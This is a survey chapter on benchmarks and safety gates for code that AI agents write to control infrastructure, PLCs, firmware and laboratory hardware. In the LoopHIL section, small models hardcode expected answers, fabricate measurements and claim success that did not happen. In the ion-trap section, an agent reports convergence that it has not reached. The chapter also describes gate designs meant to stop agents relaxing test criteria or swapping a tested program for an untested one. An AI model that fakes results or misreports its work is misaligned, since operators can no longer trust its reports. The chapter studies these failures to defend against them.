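A checker's model of a program can be incomplete. An earlier version of the same tool ignored the timers in a traffic-light program, so the lights in its model never changed and every safety rule passed. Dantas and colleagues call this vacuous verification. An easy precaution is to plant a known fault in the program and see whether the checker finds it.

Proofs are still useful despite this objection. The faulty key release was a real error, and the programmers corrected it before anyone used the system. A wrong rule is also easier to find once somebody has written it down.

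For an individual device, the maker can list many of the hazards. A heater's maker knows how hot the heater can get, how fast it can safely warm up and how much water must cover it. The maker can ship those limits with the device, and a gate can check every program against them, whether a person or a model wrote it. This would save thousands of owners from writing the same rules, and the maker probably knows the heater better than they do.

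The reply fails where the hazard depends on something the maker can't see. A setting of 70 °C suits a tank of water but is above the boiling point of acetone. A heater and a valve can each stay within their own limits while the heater warms a sealed vessel behind the closed valve. *Safe-SDL*'s compatibility rule takes one line to write, but somebody has to list which materials are compatible. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty devices form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No maker is responsible for these combinations, so the owner has to find out which matter and check again whenever somebody connects a new pipe.

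## Benchmark tests of code that models write for machines

A proof needs a written rule and a model of the machine, and most code that language models write comes with neither. Researchers usually test the code instead. They give a model a fixed set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and count how many of its programs meet a pass criterion. The criterion affects the score as much as the model does. The criteria in use form a ladder with four rungs:

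1. The text parses, which means that it follows the rules of its format.
2. It compiles or, for Terraform, produces an executable plan.
3. It behaves correctly when it runs in a simulation or a test account.
4. It is safe, which can mean that it passes a security scanner or that it keeps the machine within limits even when a sensor fails.

The pump program with the misplaced overload line reaches the second rung. It also reaches the third unless a test overloads the motor while the tank is below 30%.

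### Valid Terraform files and secure ones

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) measured validity, planning and security separately. In May 2026, seven models attempted 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. Each model tried every task five times under each of six prompts, producing 510 files. Some prompts did not mention security, and the most detailed ones listed the exact rules the file had to meet.

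The researchers also ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, which compare a configuration with a list of known mistakes. A file passed Trivy if the scanner found no problem of medium or higher severity, and it passed Checkov only if it broke none of that scanner's rules.

| Model | Valid | Valid with an executable plan | Passes Trivy | Passes Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.2% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
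| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 63.5% | 0.8% | 0% |

The "valid" and "plan" columns are shares of all 510 files. The scanner columns are shares of the valid files that each model wrote with the most detailed prompts. (The paper calls its Anthropic model Claude Opus 4, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4.5.)

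WizardCoder, a small open model, wrote almost as many valid files as Gemini and slightly more files with an executable plan, but only one of its 121 files passed the security scanner Trivy. GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files but did far worse than Claude and Gemini on Trivy. A team that picks a model by its share of valid files could easily pick one that writes insecure code.

The drop from "valid" to "plan" is less serious than it looks, because in 346 of the 413 failed plans the file declared a variable without giving it a value, which a user could have supplied separately. In the Checkov column, the most common failures with the detailed prompts were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region. Many owners need neither, so 23.1% is not the share of files that were safe to use.

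Asking for security in the prompt helped the larger models. Only four of Claude's files passed the Trivy scanner when the prompt left security out, compared with 124 when it listed the rules. But 51 of GPT-5.4's files passed with general security advice and only 24 with the full list, because the model attempted more complicated encryption setups and got them wrong. Scanner feedback also helped. After one round, 61.4% of GPT-5.4's revised files passed Trivy, up from 17.7% of its first attempts, though only 2.8% passed Checkov, another scanner. It makes sense to both list the rules in the prompt and scan the result.

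### How human engineers compare

A scanner will find something in almost any file, so the scores above are hard to interpret without a comparison to human-written files. Shaw ran the same three scanners on 634 human-written files and on the output of 12 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human-written files averaged 2.66 findings per resource.

Small files have more findings per resource whether a person or a model writes them, so the ratio of 3.2 to 3.9 compares files of similar size. The gap was largest in the smallest files. Model-written files that declared one resource had 4.9 times as many findings as human-written ones. For files with 20 or more resources, the figure was 1.4 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers who skim short files and study long ones are therefore misdirecting their effort.

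The main weakness of this comparison is that 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that followed the instructions was bound to produce findings. Without those prompts, the models still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings as the humans, so the prompts don't explain the whole gap. It is less clear how insecure the models are by default. Only 15 prompts were neutral on security, and the ratio for neutral prompts was 4.0 in Shaw's classification and 2.5 in an outside auditor's. The human files also came from public collections of reference and production-style infrastructure, which may be tidier than an ordinary company's.

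Three security practitioners also judged whether the scenarios posed a meaningful security decision. Their agreement was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts can't agree on what a security test should contain, scores on the fourth rung will depend heavily on who wrote the test.

The share of valid files also depends on the tasks. In Shaw's tests, 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models were valid, compared with about 80% in the tests by Vargas and colleagues. Shaw used four file formats, and 40 of the 100 tasks required whole systems with many connected services.

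### Faulty answer keys and real deployments

The best-known Terraform benchmark, IaC-Eval (2024), contains 458 tasks. GPT-4 solved about 19% of them on its first attempt. However, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark's own reference scripts for *IaC Generation with LLMs*, and 89% passed the initial setup but only 59% passed the plan step. A model that copied these scripts exactly would therefore have failed 41% of the tasks under the same conditions. The causes of the failures included errors in the scripts and missing packages.

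The researchers repaired the benchmark and replaced the real AWS account with an emulator on their own computer. On the repaired version, their baseline solved 27.1% of the tasks, so the faulty scripts do not explain most of the low scores. When the model received structured documentation about each resource, 75.3% of its files passed the technical checks and 62.6% also matched what the user asked for.

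Checking code while it is being written has a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work among several agents and returns errors from validators and trial deployments to them. With this system, GPT-5 scored 74.0 on IaC-Eval, compared with 54.9 when it could only look up documentation. Without the feedback from trial deployments, the score fell to 56.9, so most of the gain came from that feedback.

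An executable plan can still fail when the cloud company carries it out. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, therefore deployed files to a real AWS test account. They used 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, because CloudFormation can delete everything after a failed test. Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy.

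The models in that study, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but the pattern in their results is still useful. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 30.2% of tasks at the first attempt and on 95.5% within 15 attempts when it could read the error messages. With hints from a human engineer, all six models exceeded 90%. Yet only 25.2% of the final files in a sample contained everything the user had asked for, and only 8.4% of the deployable files passed the security check. An agent can retry until the deployment works and still leave out a backup or leave a port open, because neither fault produces an error message.

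### PLC programs that compile

Agents4PLC was an early system that used several agents to write and check PLC code. Only 23 of its tasks were public at first. *AutoPLC*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, reports that Agents4PLC's code compiled for all 23 tasks and passed formal verification on 60.9% of them, while the paper's own system passed on 78.3%.

AutoPLC's main benchmark has 914 tasks from code libraries for CODESYS and Siemens controllers. The system retrieves similar solved cases and suitable library functions before it writes any code. It then sends compiler errors back to the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for up to three rounds. Its programs compiled on 92.9% of the CODESYS tasks and on 92.7% and 91.1% of the two Siemens sets. Without the system, the same model's programs compiled on 57.7%, 15.2% and 26.7%.

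On 151 tasks from a Siemens library, AutoPLC's code compiled for 92.7% of tasks with the retrieval of solved cases switched on and 60.3% with it off. (The 62.4% given for AutoPLC in a later comparison is its average on formal verification, not compilation.) The solved cases came from the same libraries as the tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded cases whose names overlapped with the task's, but cases with similar logic could remain. A plant with few solved examples of its own should therefore expect a compilation rate closer to the lower figure.

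Successful compilation is also weak evidence that a program behaves correctly. The researchers ran test suites on 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and a rival system had produced compilable code. AutoPLC's code passed every test on 35 tasks (49%), and the rival's did so on 34. AutoPLC had produced far more compilable programs overall, but it had almost no advantage on the tasks where both systems' code compiled.

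Five engineers and doctoral students rated samples of the code. The median safety score for programs that compiled was 5 out of 5, but the raters' comments were more critical. One program accepted a frequency of zero or below. Another was meant to stop a motor from running forwards and backwards at once, but it checked the buttons instead of the relays. A relay takes time to switch, so the button's state does not show whether the relay has switched. The program would pass a logic test that left out this delay.

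### PLC programs inside a plant project

Real control code has to fit into a project with existing signals and functions. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its system lets an agent compile code, run it on a simulated controller, change the inputs and read the outputs. Any edit cancels the earlier test results, so the agent can't test one version and deliver another.

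The researchers first tested SemaPLC on an extended Agents4PLC benchmark of 117 stand-alone tasks, 53 of which they had to revise because of defects such as wrong constants and contradictory rules. SemaPLC passed 72.6% of the tasks on average and 82.1% with GPT-5.5. A program passed if a model checker confirmed at least 80% of its rules, so with about five rules per task, it could break one and still pass. On the other hand, the checker could neither confirm nor refute any of the 174 rules for programs with a common type of timer, and the scoring counts such rules as failures.

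A second set had 65 tasks from ten industrial plants. Here the researchers ran each program next to a hidden reference program and counted the outputs that matched exactly:

| System, average of seven models | Compiles in the project | Text contains the expected elements | Outputs match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7 | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
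| SemaPLC | 89.4 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC's code compiled for every project but scored only 65.4 on outputs. Searching a program's text for expected elements was a poor substitute for running it. Among the three older systems, LLM4PLC scored highest on the text search but lowest on outputs.

The output score is an average, not a share of finished tasks. A program with nine correct outputs out of ten gets 90 points in a scenario, even if the wrong one opens the drain. The score also excludes outputs named as alarms or faults, so a program with a broken alarm can still score 100.

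In one task from a coking refinery, the program had to send a value of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. SemaPLC's first compiled version sent 2,500 in both cases. A reviewer could easily overlook this error because both numbers appear in the specification. The agent found it by forcing a low flow and reading the output, then corrected the program.

Tu and colleagues also added the checks one at a time, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The output score was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 after adding a review against the specification, 43.7 after adding a compiler and 54.1 after adding runtime tests. The runtime tests hardly changed the number of programs that compiled, so most of the 10.4-point gain came from better program behaviour. They also raised average use per task from 74,000 to 129,000 tokens (the units of text that models process).

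Even with all the checks, wrong values made up 24.4% of the results. About 70% of these wrong values occurred when an input was outside its normal range. The test set may contain more such scenarios, but a plant depends most on its control program when a reading is out of range.

### Why the right toolpath is not enough

A G-code file without loops has hardly anything to compile, and almost any list of movements parses. A useful benchmark therefore has to compare the movements with the intended ones. One measure is the Hausdorff distance, which GLLM, a 2025 system that turns plain-language instructions into G-code, uses in its test of functional correctness. For two paths *A* and *B*, it is

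*d*(*A*, *B*) = max( max over *a* of min over *b* of |*a* − *b*| , max over *b* of min over *a* of |*a* − *b*| )

where *a* and *b* are points on the two paths. In words, find the point on either path that is farthest from the other path, and measure that gap. If a model ends the 40 mm groove at X = 45 instead of X = 50, the distance is 5 mm. A benchmark could accept anything below, say, 0.1 mm.

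This distance detects errors in the path's shape but not in speed. Replacing `G1` with `G0` in the groove program is dangerous but leaves the path unchanged, so the distance is zero. It is also zero if the model leaves out the command that starts the cutter spinning, or if the machine follows the path backwards. A G-code benchmark needs separate tests for speed, order and spindle commands, and it has to include the clamps to test for collisions.

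### Firmware that prints the right message

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested firmware written by newer models than those in the other benchmarks. Their system, EmbedGym, runs the finished program on a simulated chip connected to simulated sensors, displays, motors and circuits. The benchmark has 598 tasks on four kinds of chip. Eight models attempted each task under three conditions, for 14,352 runs in total.

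| What the agent could use | Firmware that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the running program's printed output | 80.8% |
| The same, plus control of the inputs and a view of the hardware | 89.1% |

Seeing printed output helped agents very little because they broke almost as many working programs as they repaired. In one task, the firmware had to switch a sensor between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent set the wrong bit, so the sensor never measured ultraviolet, and the program kept printing zero. Zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors, so the agent saw nothing wrong. It found the mistake when it could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the program still printed zero.

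Hidden tests grade the firmware by checking the state of the hardware. A test might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button and check whether the display shows 31 and the alarm pin is on. An older method runs the firmware and checks the messages it prints. This method would pass firmware with an inverted pin, which can print "alarm on" while the alarm is off. When Zhao and colleagues checked the hardware state, 25% to 38% of the firmware that had passed the older test failed, depending on the chip. So did 29% to 39% of the firmware that had been accepted only because it compiled.

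The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks with full use of the simulator, so the drop after compilation is not a permanent limit on what models can do. Better tools helped weaker models even more. On the hardest combination of chip and software, the pass rate of the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL rose from 27% to 58%.

Among the runs that failed despite full access, 43.1% failed because the agent overlooked an error visible in its own test results, and another 34.9% failed because the agent had tried only normal inputs. An independent test after the agent finishes is therefore worth running even if the agent has already tested its work.

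To check the simulator, the researchers loaded 60 programs onto real boards. The results matched the simulation for 59 of them, and all 30 programs that had passed in simulation also worked on the boards. This is good evidence, but the sample is small. If 9.5% of all simulated passes failed on real boards, a random sample of 30 would still contain no failures about one time in 20.

### Letting the process respond

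In EmbedGym's tests, a script sets the sensor readings in advance, so turning on a heater does not necessarily raise the temperature reading. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, October 2026) describes a five-task benchmark that adds a simulation of the physical process. The easiest task closely resembles the pump program and uses the same two thresholds, but the pump must also stop if the level reading is more than a second old.

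The second task shows why the process has to respond to the program. A chamber's heater must switch on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C, and the chamber must never exceed 56 °C. The chamber reacts slowly and can keep warming after the heater stops, so a program with the right thresholds can pass a test of its logic and still overheat the chamber. The specification requires the agent to switch the heater off early, between 50 and 52 °C, if the temperature is rising.

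In the main condition, each model attempted each task three times. On each attempt, it had up to an hour to build and test its firmware, and could submit it once for hidden tests. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts, the open model Qwen3.5 27B passed nine, GPT-5.4 mini passed eight, and the smallest Qwen model passed none. With so few attempts, GPT-5.4's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%, and the results don't show which of the next two models is better.

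This benchmark comes closest to testing the fourth rung for machines. Firmware had to respond safely to old or garbled sensor readings and, in one task, never run a compressor with the vent open. However, the firmware exchanged short text messages with the simulated process instead of switching pins, so an inverted heater pin, which EmbedGym can detect, could not occur. EmbedGym could miss a slow chamber that overheats, so a heater manufacturer needs both tests.

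### How far scores fall

The benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the falls within a row of this table mean more than the differences between rows.

| Test | Valid, compiles or deploys | Does what the task asks | Passes a safety or security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform, Claude Opus 4.5 with detailed security prompts (Vargas and colleagues) | 79% | Not tested | 73% (Trivy), 18% (Checkov) |
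| Terraform, GPT-5.4 with the same prompts (Vargas and colleagues) | 86% | Not tested | 14% (Trivy), 1% (Checkov) |
| CloudFormation, six older models with feedback and human hints (Zhang and colleagues) | Over 90% | 25% | 8% of deployable files |
| PLC, AutoPLC with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Yang and colleagues) | 93% of CODESYS tasks | 49% of the 71 tasks tested | Expert ratings only |
| PLC projects, SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 (Tu and colleagues) | 100% | 65 points out of 100 | Alarm outputs not scored |
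| Firmware, eight models with compiler messages only (Zhao and colleagues) | 99.7% | 80% | No separate test |

For the Terraform rows, the percentages are shares of all 170 files that the model wrote with the most detailed prompts, including invalid ones.

Getting PLC code and firmware to compile is nearly a solved problem, so the compilation rate a vendor advertises measures only the easy part of the task. The share of tasks on which the code behaves correctly still ranges from about half to nearly all, and it rises when the agent can run its code and change the inputs. The evidence is weakest on safety. Cloud researchers have scanners with hundreds of rules, but the PLC and firmware benchmarks have no comparable list, partly because the dangerous outputs differ between machines.

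### Where a simulator differs from the machine

A simulated test can only include the parts and faults built into the simulator. The one disagreement between EmbedGym and the real boards came from a compass chip. The simulated chip followed the manufacturer's data sheet and froze its reading until the firmware had read all three axes. The chip on the board was a compatible copy that didn't freeze its reading, so faulty firmware appeared to work. This mismatch was harmless, but a copy stricter than the data sheet would make good firmware fail after it had passed every simulated test.

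Timing is another difference. Tu and colleagues compared outputs at sampled moments, so they could miss a valve that opened briefly between two samples and left no lasting effect. They also warn that a different cycle time, slower inputs and outputs, or another maker's software would require new tests.

The test and the program can also share a mistake. SemaPLC's agent derives its tests from the same written requirement as its code. If it reads "stop when the level is high" as 90% when the engineer meant 80%, the program will still pass the test. In a benchmark, the hidden reference programs catch this mistake. A plant that orders a new program has no such reference, so someone who did not write the code has to state the expected outputs, preferably before the agent starts.

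## Laboratory experiments with agents on real hardware

An agent that can run its program on the real machine does not depend on a simulator's accuracy, but its mistakes can break something. Several research groups published such experiments in 2026. In the most detailed account, from Duke University, an agent wrote control programs for an apparatus that traps single ions (electrically charged atoms), and a gate checked each program before it ran.

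### One script's path through the gate

An ion trap holds ions in a vacuum with electric fields while lasers cool and probe them. The equipment drifts, so physicists must keep measuring and readjusting it. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave this work to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. ARTIQ, the laboratory's control system, times laser pulses and voltages to the nanosecond. Earlier automated systems mostly chose values for routines that physicists had written. This agent also wrote the routines, in Python, so nobody could approve a fixed list of them in advance.

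Suppose the agent wants to scan a laser's frequency:

1. The agent submits its script as a tool call. It has a connection to the gate but none to ARTIQ or the hardware.
2. A screening program reads the script without running it and rejects recognisable forbidden operations.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the devices, and lists every hardware operation in order.
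4. The gate runs a bounds check on each operation, such as a frequency, an amplitude or an output voltage, using the operator's limits for that device.
5. If every operation passes, the gate issues a token, a digital permit for this one call with exactly these contents. The token works only once.
6. The gate forwards the call, ARTIQ runs the script on the hardware, and the agent receives the measurements and any error messages.
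7. The gate records the call and its decision in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

No language model takes part in the gate's decision. The same script gets the same answer under the same limits, so an agent can't get a rejected script approved by resubmitting it unchanged. The gate stores a hash of each script that has passed the simulation. If the agent resubmits an identical script, it gets a new token without another simulated run. This saves time, but an operator who tightens a limit has to cancel the stored approvals by hand.

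### Blocked calls and withheld equipment

The gate blocks a call whenever its check is inconclusive, for example because the simulation computer doesn't respond or the script uses a device the operator hasn't set limits for. The operator can then add limits or approve that one call.

Some operations always need a person's approval, mainly those that could damage the hardware irreversibly. Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field also needs approval, because it releases all the ions and staff have to load new ones. So does using instruments outside ARTIQ, because the simulator has no models of them. To avoid a prompt for every repeat, the operator can approve a set number of uses in advance and withdraw that approval at any time.

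The agent can't use two pieces of equipment at all. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. Its operations appear in the simulator's list, and the gate rejects any script that contains them. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. Its power supply is connected separately, outside ARTIQ, and the agent has no interface to it. Having no interface is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone having configured the gate correctly.

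### What the agent achieved and where it got stuck

The trap at Duke held a calcium ion and a molecular ion made from calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. The agent built a calibration in five stages. It cooled the ions, found the right laser frequency, cooled them further, switched the calcium ion between two states, and measured how long that ion kept its quantum phase. Each stage began with a short prompt, such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion". The operator supplied facts about the equipment when the agent needed them.

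The agent needed no advice in four of the five stages. In the third, the operator told it to take more measurements and fit curves to them instead of relying on single points, and then asked for a faster sequence. The agent rewrote its program and cut the cooling time from about 80 milliseconds to 19 with similar results. After the calibration, the calcium ion could be switched between its states with a contrast of 0.975, where 1 would be perfect. Wang and colleagues have yet to carry out their planned systematic comparison with the laboratory's hand-written programs.

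A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply. The agent had to measure the noise with the ion and use a separate waveform generator to send an opposing signal to a coil. The ion's signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without this compensation, and lasted about 1,480 microseconds with it. Synchronising the measurements with the mains, an independent way to avoid the noise, gave almost the same figure, which is good evidence that the agent's waveform cancelled the field.

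The agent needed repeated help to reach this result. It kept adjusting the strength and delay of the whole waveform after this had stopped working, and repeatedly reported that it had converged. The coil and amplifier shifted each frequency in the signal differently, so no single delay could cancel them all, and the operator had to redirect the agent.

Afterwards, the researchers gave the same model each sub-problem in a fresh session, and it answered correctly. They conclude that the model had the physics knowledge but failed to notice when an approach was exhausted. That is plausible, but a well-posed question already contains much of the operator's hint, and the evidence comes from one campaign. The gate could not have prevented this failure, because a useless adjustment can stay within every limit.

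### What the gate leaves out

Wang and colleagues designed the gate only to protect hardware. It doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense, so a script that keeps every voltage in range can pass even if it measures nothing of interest. The operator also has to set the right limits. Without a limit on total laser power, for example, several channels can each stay within their own limits while their combined power is too high.

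The simulation follows only one branch of a program. The simulated photon counter always returns zero, so the trace doesn't cover what the script would do if the real counter detected light. A program with many measurements has too many branches to check, so the automatic check can verify only scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on a measurement. All the calibrations met this condition, but an experiment that corrects an ion's state while it runs would not.

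In a test at the University of Maryland, the gate approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. The test used live control hardware but no signals from trapped ions. Wang and colleagues credit the result to the gate's fixed rules, but fixed rules can also reject good scripts, and the test scripts resembled the calibrations that the researchers had in mind. Even if the scripts were a random sample of future work, the false-block rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. Adversarial tests on the same system showed that the gate works within its intended scope but does not fully protect against a determined attacker.

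### Radio links on a test bench

A radio transmitter can interfere with other people's equipment, so an agent that controls one has to stay within legal limits on power and frequency. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a bench with two software-controlled radios, a small battery-style tag that reflects radio signals, and a commercial receiver.

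Each model attempted each of four tasks twice, once in its maker's ordinary coding agent and once through LoopHIL, a set of tools, instruments and checks. Before a command reaches a device, LoopHIL calculates the command's transmit power, frequency and other properties, and blocks the command if any of them exceed the limits. It also fixes the specification of the radio link before testing, so the agent can't relax the criteria later. Then it takes its own measurements and identifies the first device that fails.

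| Task | Models that succeeded without LoopHIL | With LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a plain radio signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send and decode packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets by reflection from the tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Get the commercial receiver to accept the tag's packets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

With LoopHIL, overall completion rose from 54% to 79%, and from 17% to 83% on the hardest task. Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to putting hardware in the loop, but the models had the same hardware attached in both conditions, so the gain comes from LoopHIL's tools, expert notes and checks. On the hardest task, for example, the agent could use ready-made receiver tools instead of configuring the receiver from scratch. No model failed a task with LoopHIL that it had completed without it, though one run per condition is a small sample.

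Without LoopHIL and its power limit, models transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the level the task asked for, or roughly 80 times the requested power. With LoopHIL, every run used the requested power.

The two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, often reported success that the hardware didn't support. They wrote the expected answer into their programs, or generated the "measurements" in software. Together they failed 12 of their 16 runs and made such claims in 11 of them. The larger models made no such claims in their failed runs on these tasks. LoopHIL reduced unsupported claims from seven to four, so someone using a small model still needs an independent measurement.

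LoopHIL's check was sometimes too lenient. When the researchers also asked the agents to reduce the tag's power consumption, their completion rate on the hardest task with LoopHIL fell from 83% to 17%. The extra work used up time, and power-saving changes could shift the tag's timing. LoopHIL's decoder tolerated timing errors that the commercial receiver rejected, so an agent could pass the check and still lose the link.

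### Written laboratory rules as monitors

Laboratories write their safety rules for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into a form that a robot's controller can check. For the rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach), the translation records the two substances, the actions to watch (pouring, transferring and mixing), the forbidden condition, the severity and the response. Ordinary software turns this translation into a monitor, and the language model is not used once the robot is running. Before each movement, the monitor compares the proposed action with the contents of the containers and allows, changes or blocks it.

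All the tests were run in simulation. With the trained translator, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of episodes, compared with 39.5% for the same model without the extra training. Both systems had monitors, so the difference measures the quality of the translation, not the benefit of having a monitor. False interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%.

A separate test had 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, and monitors built from the correct human-made translations caught 54. Neither version caught the remaining 16, because the system had no type of monitor for hazards such as a reaction that produces its own heat. LabGuard's reported precision of 85.4% implies seven false alarms in the 30 safe scenarios, a rate of 23%, which is much worse than 6.2%. The monitors built from human-made translations produced four. A laboratory could use such a system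 to draft its monitors, but somebody should check each translation and test each monitor on safe work before relying on it.

### A robot arm that prepares solutions

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on physical equipment that combined a robot arm, a gripper and a camera with a balance and a water-quality meter. The agent had to mix solutions to a target acidity by choosing what to add, measuring the result and deciding on the next step.

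Before each action, a gate checks that the request is in the right form, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. The procedural check, for example, stops the robot from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. If the gate refuses a request, the agent receives an explanation and makes a new plan.

LabEvolver also stores lessons from earlier trials, including why actions were blocked. Three models preparing a solution of pH 5 averaged six blocked actions and 25 minutes without these lessons, compared with 0.67 blocked actions and 13.4 minutes with them. Qwen3.5 accounts for most of the drop in blocked actions, going from 15 to two. The averages are rough because only one run was reported for each model in each condition.

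A low number of blocks is also a poor measure of success. Agents that chose actions without using feedback triggered at most one block each, and all of them failed the task. The main results do not include a rate of false blocks, so it is unclear how many refused actions would have been harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the human-written safety rules may not cover new operations or new kinds of failure.

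### What each gate can detect

A gate can act only on the information it receives. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote recipes for a sputtering machine, which deposits very thin layers of material. The control software checked each recipe and the agent's permissions, and the machine's interlocks applied as they do for human operators. One recipe ran to the end on an empty holder, because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and the control system couldn't detect its absence. Another passed without a warning but produced mirrors whose repeating layers were 20% too thick. After measuring the mirrors, the researchers gave the agent the results, and two corrections reduced the error to 0.8%. (Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.)

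A gate that tracks the state of the laboratory can catch more errors. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID, which keeps a digital twin of a liquid-handling robot and its containers. Every block of commands must run successfully on the twin before the robot moves. When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the twin rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is only 71.2 mm long. The agent used seven tips instead.

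But the twin did not model the film of dye left inside those seven tips. The film added about 41% to later transfers and made the dry eighth tip look faulty. The agent found the cause by swapping the tips' roles on the real robot. The mistake did little harm because these tests used only food dye and water.

| Gate | What it checks | Source of the limits | Reported effect on time | Physical equipment |
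|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke ion trap | Simulated operations of one script | Operator's settings for each device | No figure; identical scripts skip the simulation | Yes |
| LoopHIL | Each radio command, then the measured signal | Bench settings and radio regulations | Half the time, where a model succeeded both with and without it | Yes |
| LabGuard | Each movement and the contents of containers | Written rules that a model translates | 27.4 seconds per cycle instead of 24.1 in a pouring test | No |
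| LabEvolver | Each action, the stage of the experiment and the tracked state | Rules written by people | No separate figure for the gate | Yes |
| VERID | Each block of commands against the digital twin | Equipment dimensions, volumes and chemical rules | No figure; the simulation skips waiting periods | Yes |
| Sputtering machine | The recipe, the agent's permissions and the interlocks | Control software and permission settings | No figure | Yes |

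None of these gates can reliably show whether a scientific result is real, but requiring a calculation can help. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, asked models whether measurements from a diamond sensor contained a particular signal. As GPT-5.5 reasoned for longer, its rate of false detections rose from 15% to 53%. When the researchers required a calculation of the expected signal first, the rate stayed below 4% for all three models.

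### Who sets the limits and who waits

Facilities can set limits in the gate or closer to the machine. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends putting them in firmware or the control system wherever possible, and treating an agent as "a fallible operator". *Lightfall* (2026) describes this arrangement at an X-ray facility where an agent operated real equipment. There, the device controllers and separate safety systems reject unsafe commands from any source.

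The agent can help draft the limits. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the user and the agent agree on a range for every setting before the experiments start. They base the hardware limits on what the equipment can sustain, not on its absolute maximum. The gate then rejects any proposal that leaves out a setting, instead of filling in a default that nobody chose. Letting the agent help with the limits is sensible as long as the user makes the final decision and the agent can't change the ranges later.

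Software checks take little staff time, but human approvals can delay an experiment for hours if nobody is there to give them. Giving the agent less freedom can reduce the number of approvals needed. In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out more than 850 tasks over 90 days. It worked mainly from procedures that experts had written and reviewed, and it stopped to ask when a required check failed. Such an agent is easier to check than one that writes new control code, though it can do less on its own.

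Another way is to approve a whole series of experiments at once. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person's approval includes the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections into the instrument, which the agent can't exceed. A person can also stop the agent at any time, but an injection that has already started will continue. The sputtering machine also took about 30 seconds to shut down completely after an abort. Anyone who approves a series in advance therefore has to allow for what the machine will still do after someone stops it.

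*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes four measures for comparing gates: how often the system breaks a limit, how many dangerous actions the gate stops, how many normal actions it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state after a failure. LabGuard's tests cover the first three, but only in simulation. On real control hardware, the Duke team measured how often normal actions were blocked. Penkov and colleagues timed a shutdown. A laboratory that wants to choose between these designs would have to make the missing measurements on its own equipment.

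## Deployments on a Mars rover, in a protein laboratory and in factory engineering

NASA, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the automation company Wipro PARI have each used text written by AI models in work they depend on. Their accounts show that a chain from model to machine, with checks along the way, can work outside a test. Readers can't estimate a failure rate from these accounts, because organisations seldom publicise projects that went badly.

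### Planning a drive on Mars

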